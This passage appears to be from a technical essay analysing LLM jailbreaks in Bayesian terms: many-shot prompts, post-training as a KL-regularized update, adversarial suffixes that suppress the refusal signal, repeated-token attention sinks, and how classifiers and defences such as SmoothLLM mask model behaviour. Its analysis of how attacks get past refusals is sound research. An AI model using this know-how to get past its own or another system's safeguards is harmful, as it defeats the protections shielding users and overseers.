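The low starting log-odds in many-shot tests come largely from post-training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that one common form of post-training has the same mathematics as a Bayesian update. In this form of reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards a model for good text and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and r(x) is the reward for a text x, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

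average reward − β · D(π‖π₀),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the objective as β · log Z − β · D(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. In this formula, the original model takes the place of the prior and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce only the text with the highest reward.

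The formula does not imply that post-training changes only the prior over writers. Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse or comply, refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and β is 0.2. The update then divides the odds of complying by exp(5), or about 148. The result depends on whether this factor applies to each reply or to the choice of writer.

| Compliant examples in the prompt | Forecast of compliance before training | After the update, applied to each reply | After the update, applied to the prior over writers |
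|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.80 |

If the reward applies to each reply after every prompt (third column), compliance stays rare however many examples the prompt contains, but if the reward depends only on which writer produced the text (fourth column), ten examples are enough to undo its effect. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) defines the update separately for each prompt, as in the third column.

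The third column describes a model that reaches the optimum on every prompt, and real training may fall well short of that. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent π*. Fan does not claim that practical algorithms reach the optimum, since many maximize something that only approximates the stated objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. If training includes few prompts with hundreds of bad examples, errors on those prompts barely affect the average reward, as with rare contexts in pretraining.

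The reward can also be wrong. It usually comes from another network that predicts human preferences, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Their account also doesn't explain some regularities, such as the finding in one set of experiments that the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model.

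The formula is directly relevant to many-shot prompts because it implies that a finite reward can make a behaviour very rare but can't remove it. The reward only multiplies a text's probability by a positive number. Removing the behaviour would require a rule that gives every text showing it a probability of exactly zero, which Korbak and colleagues describe as another possible target for training.

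### Whether post-training changes only the prior

Arora and colleagues used their law to test how post-training changes a model. They further trained the transformers that had learned from five artificial sources, using text from only one of those sources. A small amount of this training changed the fitted prior a lot but left the probabilities within each source almost the same. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. But with enough training, the probabilities within the other sources changed too.

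Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, did not fit the simple account because it changed the probabilities within every source, and even lowered those within the preferred one. All four laws fitted the curves less well as this training continued.

Arora and colleagues compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior still approached its maximum. They take this as evidence that post-training lowers the prior of a behaviour without making it harder to learn from examples. This resembles the fourth column of the table, in which the examples eventually cancel the update.

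The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the fitted prior is only as reliable as the law used to fit it. The post-trained version also learned better from examples on most of the other tests, so post-training had changed more than just its prior over tasks. Still, the result agrees with earlier work, cited by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which fine-tuning raised the power-law curve without changing its slope.

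Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result by training directly on many-shot prompts. They fine-tuned the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were prompts in which an assistant repeatedly insulted the user or answered harmful questions, then gave an appropriate final reply. They measured the log loss on bad replies after up to 48 bad examples. For insults, the slope of the loss against the number of examples, on logarithmic axes, went from −0.013 to 0.001, so more examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope was also no longer negative on two sets of harmful questions that they had not used in training, but it remained negative, at −0.011, on the set that they had used.

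A lower prior could flatten a curve for a while, because the log loss of a mixture barely changes until the evidence approaches the prior log-odds. But if each example added two bits, as in the two-writer mixture, the prior would need to be about one in 10²⁹ for the odds to be only even after 48 examples.

A simpler explanation relies on the "staged" writer. The new training distribution changes the reference predictor, as it did for the regression networks trained on attacked prompts. The new predictor would include a component in which bad examples do not predict the assistant's own behaviour, so the curve would flatten. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, which suggests that it had not simply stopped using them.

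Another of their results fits the same explanation. The original model's curves were flatter on most of the test sets when made-up speaker labels replaced the markers that the model had learned to associate with its own replies. A Bayesian reader should treat the examples as weaker evidence about the assistant if the labels suggest that someone else wrote them.

Still, this explanation came after the result, and the fine-tuned model might have learned only to refuse whenever it sees a long run of bad replies. To distinguish these explanations, someone could compare the model's forecast for the next reply inside the invented conversation with its forecast for its own reply. If the model treats the conversation as staged, its forecast for the invented reply should move towards bad behaviour as the examples accumulate, while its forecast for its own reply should not. A model that had learned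 only to refuse might forecast a refusal in both places.

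## Optimized suffixes and repeated text

Anyone who reads a many-shot prompt can see which behaviour its examples support. An adversarial suffix usually looks like gibberish, so it is much harder to see why it makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some suffixes work on many requests, and some also work on models the attacker did not target.

There are two main explanations for why an optimized suffix makes a model comply with a harmful request. In the evidence account, the suffix really is more typical of text in which harmful requests get compliant replies, although people can't see why, so a Bayes mixture that read the suffix would predict compliance too. In the loss account, the suffix prevents the network from using the evidence in the request. A Bayes mixture cannot fail this way, because later text can outweigh earlier evidence but never removes it from the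 calculation.

### Patterns that people do not notice

The evidence account has a precedent in image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes exploit non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a slight alteration can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarizes their evidence that networks could learn to classify well from images containing only such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that removing the patterns from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. The patterns therefore carried real information about the labels. In Kumano's calculation, the ordinary Bayes rule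 likewise relied heavily on a measurement that a small shift could reverse.

Training text may contain similar patterns. Punctuation and markup could differ slightly between sources, and a suffix could combine many of these differences. In the earlier calculation, twenty tokens that each favoured "complies" by a factor of only 1.5 together provided 11.7 bits of evidence.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Suffixes might also be of both kinds. If a suffix transfers between models, that is some evidence that it uses predictive patterns, because models trained on similar text should learn similar patterns but need not have the same blind spots.

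Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes made for Qwen 2.5 3B rarely worked on Llama 3.2 1B, while suffixes made for Llama worked better on Qwen. The evidence account could explain this. If Llama needs twelve bits of evidence before it complies and Qwen needs six, a suffix that supplies twelve bits will work on both models, but one that supplies only six will fail on Llama. Transfer could also come from a weakness the two models share in how they process text, so it does not rule out the loss account.

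### Outweighing the request or losing it

The two accounts predict different effects of changing the request. Suppose that one writer always complies and the other never does, and that the log-odds of compliance are −4 bits for a borderline request and −8 bits for a plainly harmful one.

| | Borderline request | Plainly harmful request | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | −4 bits (6%) | −8 bits (0.4%) | 4 bits |
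| Suffix adds 12 bits of evidence | +8 bits (99.6%) | +4 bits (94%) | 4 bits |
| Suffix removes the evidence in the request | +6 bits (98%) | +6 bits (98%) | 0 bits |

The model complies with both requests in either case. The four-bit difference remains if the suffix only outweighs the request, but disappears if the network has lost the evidence. The test assumes that the suffix is equally informative after both requests. It also requires the model's probabilities, since compliance alone would be the same in both rows.

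### The refusal signal

Most of the evidence from inside the models concerns a single pattern of activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a direction in this activity that controls refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga.

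They then tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful requests, running each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal was strong for the bare requests and stayed strong with the random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The random-suffix control shows that unreadable text alone isn't enough to produce the effect, so a Bayesian explanation needs more than the idea that gibberish suggests an unusual writer.

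Attention heads are parts of the network that gather information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew more on the suffix and less on the request. Arditi and colleagues caution that this analysis covers one model and one suffix, and that the meaning of the refusal direction is uncertain. A weaker signal also fits both accounts, since a Bayesian predictor that had become more confident that the writer was compliant would expect fewer refusals too.

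Ball and colleagues collected far more data, making 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then trying every suffix on the other 99 requests. They modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of terms for the strength of the refusal signal before the suffix, how much the suffix reduced that signal, and how much it changed the rest of the model's activity. The reduction in the refusal signal was the most important factor in three of the four models. Interactions between the factors were relatively small.

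The sum in log-odds does little to show that the model combines evidence as a Bayesian predictor would, because the statistical method adds its terms in log-odds whatever the data. The size of the drop also depends on the pairing of suffix and request, so the suffix doesn't provide a fixed amount of evidence across requests.

For a given drop in the refusal signal, attacks were less likely to succeed when the signal started stronger, and this effect was statistically significant in three models. This does not by itself show that the evidence in the request survives the suffix, because the final signal equals the starting signal minus the drop, so for the same drop, a request that starts higher must also end higher. When Ball and colleagues looked at the starting signal alone, it significantly predicted failure in only one of the four models, Vicuna 13B.

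This result slightly favours the loss account, because a suffix that merely outweighed the request should have failed more often on requests with more evidence against compliance. But the requests' starting signals varied less in those three models, which makes an effect harder to detect. Some requests were also consistently easier to attack than others, so the network had kept some of the information that distinguished them.

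### A harmful request that the model still recognizes

A model that complies usually answers the request the user made, so it must still have access to the request's content. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such a model may also still represent the request as harmful. They studied three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's text, the models' activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed template that follows the user's text, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

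To show that the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made the models answer that harmless requests could cause harm. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "no", so it may have made refusal more likely without changing whether the models classified the request as harmful.

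Adversarial suffixes weakened the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high in some cases. A detector based on the harmfulness signal flagged 91% to 100% of the successful suffix prompts and passed 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. This separation between the two signals may explain a conflict that Arditi and colleagues noted with earlier work, which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

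These findings rule out a simple version of the loss account, in which the network loses the information that the request is harmful. They fit a narrower version, in which the network keeps this information but no longer uses it when choosing between refusal and compliance. The evidence account can also explain them. If the suffix is evidence that the reply's writer recognizes harmful requests and complies anyway, a Bayesian predictor should still assign a high probability to the request being harmful while expecting a compliant reply.

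One could test that explanation by looking at the model's other forecasts. A writer who knowingly helps with harmful requests would probably have other habits, such as being more willing to insult people. Because a Bayes mixture makes all its forecasts from one posterior, evidence for this writer should make those habits more probable too. Mohammadpour and Franke checked whether forecasts agreed in this way in their small transformers. If a suffix made compliance far more probable but did not affect related behaviour, a change in the posterior over writers would be a poor explanation.

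### The last tokens before the reply

The suffix seems to have most of its effect at the template tokens between the user's text and the reply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed. When they copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request, the model usually complied.

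To measure each part's influence, they used the fact that the attention step adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens is

(contribution of the group · total contribution) / (length of the total)²,

where the dot stands for the dot product of two vectors. The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to one. In the upper half of the network, the adversarial suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including hand-written attacks. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the total and the request almost none.

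Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the layer where the relation was clearest. The relation held even when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest succeeded on 20 to 60%.

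A network that updated correctly on strong evidence would draw heavily on the tokens that supplied it, so the suffix's high dominance score is not enough to support the loss account, in which the suffix displaces the request. The request's information may also still be present when its dominance score is low. Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (3, 0) and the request contributes (0, 1), for a total of (3, 1). The suffix's dominance is 0.9 and the request's is 0.1, yet later layers can still recover the request's contribution from the second number.

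The suffix comes after the request, so by the later layers, the activity at each suffix token already reflects what the request said. Attention to the suffix may therefore also carry some information about the request to the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the size of the suffix's contribution but not the particular directions it strengthens. Their blocking and copying experiments show which route the suffix's influence takes, but they don't distinguish between the two accounts, because both require such a route.

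A defence they tested gives slightly more support to the loss account. It finds the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. On a set of prompts where attacks had succeeded 60% of the time, success fell to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by about two points or less. If the models used the same strong connections to weigh ordinary evidence, those scores might have fallen further. This is weak evidence, though, because the general tests may contain few questions that depend on a short, decisive piece of text.

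### The likelihood that would decide between the accounts

The evidence account makes a claim about probabilities, so a direct test would measure them. With one writer who always complies and one who never does, Bayes' rule gives

change in log-odds = log(probability of the suffix under "complies" / probability of the suffix under "refuses"),

where both probabilities are for the suffix after the same request. If a suffix raises the probability of compliance from 1% to 90%, the log-odds change by 9.8 bits. A suffix of twenty tokens would then have to be about 900 times as probable under "complies", or 1.4 times as probable per token on average.

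The probabilities must be obtained independently of the forecast they are meant to explain, because any autoregressive model's own distribution obeys Bayes' rule automatically. Researchers could fix the two components beforehand as two versions of a model, as Wolf and colleagues did. Each version would read the request and assign a probability to the suffix. The researchers could then check whether the ratio of the two probabilities predicts the change in the original model's behaviour across many suffixes, including random strings and suffixes that fail.

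This measurement would be difficult. If an average token in the suffix had a probability of about one in a thousand, the whole suffix would have a log loss of about 200 bits under either version. The test would depend on a difference of about ten bits between the two totals, and training has done little to correct the network's predictions on text like this.

Even if the match succeeded, the network might be updating correctly on its own likelihoods when those likelihoods are wrong. It would then be consistent with itself but disagree with the reference Bayesian predictor, for which the suffix might be no evidence at all. Arditi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the networks' activity and behaviour, so their results do not settle whether the networks update correctly on their own likelihoods or whether those likelihoods are right.

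### Why small changes undo a suffix

Adversarial suffixes are often fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the characters reduced the attacks' success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) defines a suffix as k-unstable if the attack fails for every suffix that differs from it in k or more characters. This definition is an idealization because, taken literally, it also rules out completely different suffixes that happen to work.

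Such fragility can be consistent with Bayesian updating, because changing a few characters can alter many tokens. In the earlier example with twenty independent tokens, replacing two of them with neutral ones would lower the probability of "complies" only from 0.97 to 0.94. But if the tokens have five characters each, changing 10% of the characters will alter about eight of the twenty tokens. If the altered tokens are neutral, the probability falls to 0.57.

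A model that always gives its most probable reply would then be close to switching from compliance to refusal, so a suffix that was barely strong enough would fail after a much smaller change. Success could therefore fall steeply even when each token's evidence is independent and the model's probability of complying falls gradually. Altered characters could also supply evidence for "refuses", or make the request itself harder to read if the changes affect the whole prompt.

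Bayesian updating can also be fragile when tokens are informative only in combination. One wrong character makes a password invalid, and a missing bracket can break valid code. Similarly, if an exact format usually preceded compliance in the training text, a slightly different format might provide almost no evidence that compliance would follow. An extreme case occurs in Cohen and colleagues' imitator when one model of the demonstrator behaves differently after a particular event.

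However, adding a component with a secret password cannot explain every suffix. A specific string of twenty tokens that never appeared in training would have a negligible prior probability of being the password. A component that accepted any string as a password would avoid this problem, but it would also make random suffixes work, and random suffixes did not restore compliance in the test by Arditi and colleagues. The explanation must include a pattern that the model could have learned from its training text and that distinguishes working suffixes from random ones.

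To help test whether the tokens act independently, researchers could replace one token at a time with a neutral one and record the change in the log-odds of compliance. If a suffix supplies 11.7 bits and its twenty tokens are independent, the losses should add up to 11.7 bits. If each replacement removed eight bits, the losses would add up to 160 bits, so the tokens would have to act mainly in combination. A Bayesian explanation would then need components in which the combination is meaningful, and researchers could use the likelihood measurement to check whether any plausible component meets that requirement.

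### A word repeated a thousand times

Repeated text is simpler to analyse. Suppose a prompt repeats one word 1,000 times, and a predictor treats each new token as either another copy or something else. Laplace's rule, which gave the generalizing forecast in the three-coin example, puts the probability of another copy at 1001/1002, or about 0.999. Yet some language models stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text. In one case, Pythia 12B switched to a passage about 3D printing that closely resembled a page in its training data.

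A Bayesian predictor can stop repeating a token. After 1,000 copies, a predictor that follows Laplace's rule has about a 50% chance of stopping somewhere in the next 1,000 tokens, because the small chances of stopping at each token add up. But the probability it assigns to another copy should keep rising as it reads more of them. If a network's probability starts to fall, the network has either inferred that long runs tend to end at about that length or failed to use all the evidence.

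*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a mechanism that normally helps models write fluently. Many transformers give an unusually large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2, the first attention layer distinguishes this token from the others. Its heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has none before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive pattern of activity. A neuron in the next stage responds by adding very large values to the token's activity, and these attract attention in later layers.

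A long run of identical tokens disrupts this mechanism. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of 1,000 identical vectors is that same vector. The first layer therefore produces nearly the same output for a token late in the run as for a token on its own. The network marks the repeated tokens as if they were first tokens, and they attract far too much attention.

Yona and colleagues also prove a theorem about transformers with the usual positional encodings. If a fixed prefix precedes n copies of a token, the network's activity at the last copy approaches its activity for that token alone as n grows. For example, if every token received equal attention, a ten-token prefix would receive 91% of the total after one copy but only 1% after 1,000. As n grows, the activity therefore depends less and less on the number of copies and on the prefix, which may contain the instruction to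 repeat the word.

Laplace's rule gives another copy a probability of 2/3 after one copy and 0.999 after 1,000. If a network's activity is the same in both cases, its forecast must be the same too. The theorem therefore describes a loss of evidence that occurs whatever the repeated word suggests about its source. Dividing by the total attention weight helped the regression networks of Kang and colleagues handle long prompts, but here it hides how many examples the network has read.

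The theorem does not say how many copies it takes for the problem to appear, and the measurements vary widely.

| Model | Copies needed to produce an attention sink |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 |

Switching off the neurons responsible greatly reduced the abnormal activity, both for the first token and for the repeated ones. Yona and colleagues then held one neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. This prevented the failure in their examples, and scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points in each of three models. Because such a narrow repair worked, the failure is unlikely to have come from a reasoned prediction that the run would end.

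The explanation is incomplete. Repeating some words did not produce attention sinks in Llama 2, while some sequences without exact repeats did. The way the first layer identifies the first token also seems to be specific to Llama 2. It is still unclear why attention sinks lead models to reproduce training data.

The worst-case bound on a Bayes mixture would give a numerical test. Suppose the prompt keeps repeating the word, but after 1,000 copies the network's probability of another copy falls to one half and stays there. Each further copy then adds one bit to the network's loss. After 100 more copies, its regret against a component that always repeats would be at least 100 bits. A Bayes mixture could have that much regret only if the component's prior were below one in 10³⁰. Such a small prior would be hard to defend for a model trained on ordinary web pages, where long runs of a repeated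 character or word occur.

### What safeguards hide in newer models

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the internal measurements of suffixes and repeated words come from open models released in 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B took many more repeats to disrupt than Llama 1 7B, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish a trend. Suffix attacks still work on some models. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that suffixes changed 122 of 264 answers from a document-judging model, and considers whether the model follows them as instructions or reacts to particular words. These results don't show how the largest models of 2026 update on such text.

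Testing a deployed model does not easily fill the gap, because the user sees the output of a whole system. Many developers add a classifier that blocks requests or replies it judges harmful. Suppose one model complies with 60% of suffix prompts and its classifier catches 98% of those cases. Another model complies with 6%, and its classifier catches 80%. In both systems, 1.2% of the attacks succeed, even though the first model is ten times as likely to comply.

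Classifiers can also distort comparisons between kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues took the prompts that had succeeded against their three chat models and gave them to Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. It flagged 98 to 100% of those with adversarial suffixes but only 0 to 18% of those that used persuasion. Someone who tested the chat models together with the classifier would conclude that suffixes hardly work and persuasion works well, even though the chat models had complied with all of these prompts.

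Some defences change the text that the model reads. *SmoothLLM* runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and chooses a reply by majority vote. Its output therefore reflects forecasts for the altered prompts and doesn't show how the model would have responded to the original. Similarly, if a service rejects long runs of repeated words before they reach the model, the refusal is not evidence of whether the model can keep count.

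To find out how the predictor itself updates, researchers need its probabilities on the exact prompt, with these safeguards switched off. They can get these probabilities from open models. For closed models, they generally depend on the developer, who may provide a version without classifiers but still withhold the probabilities the likelihood test requires.
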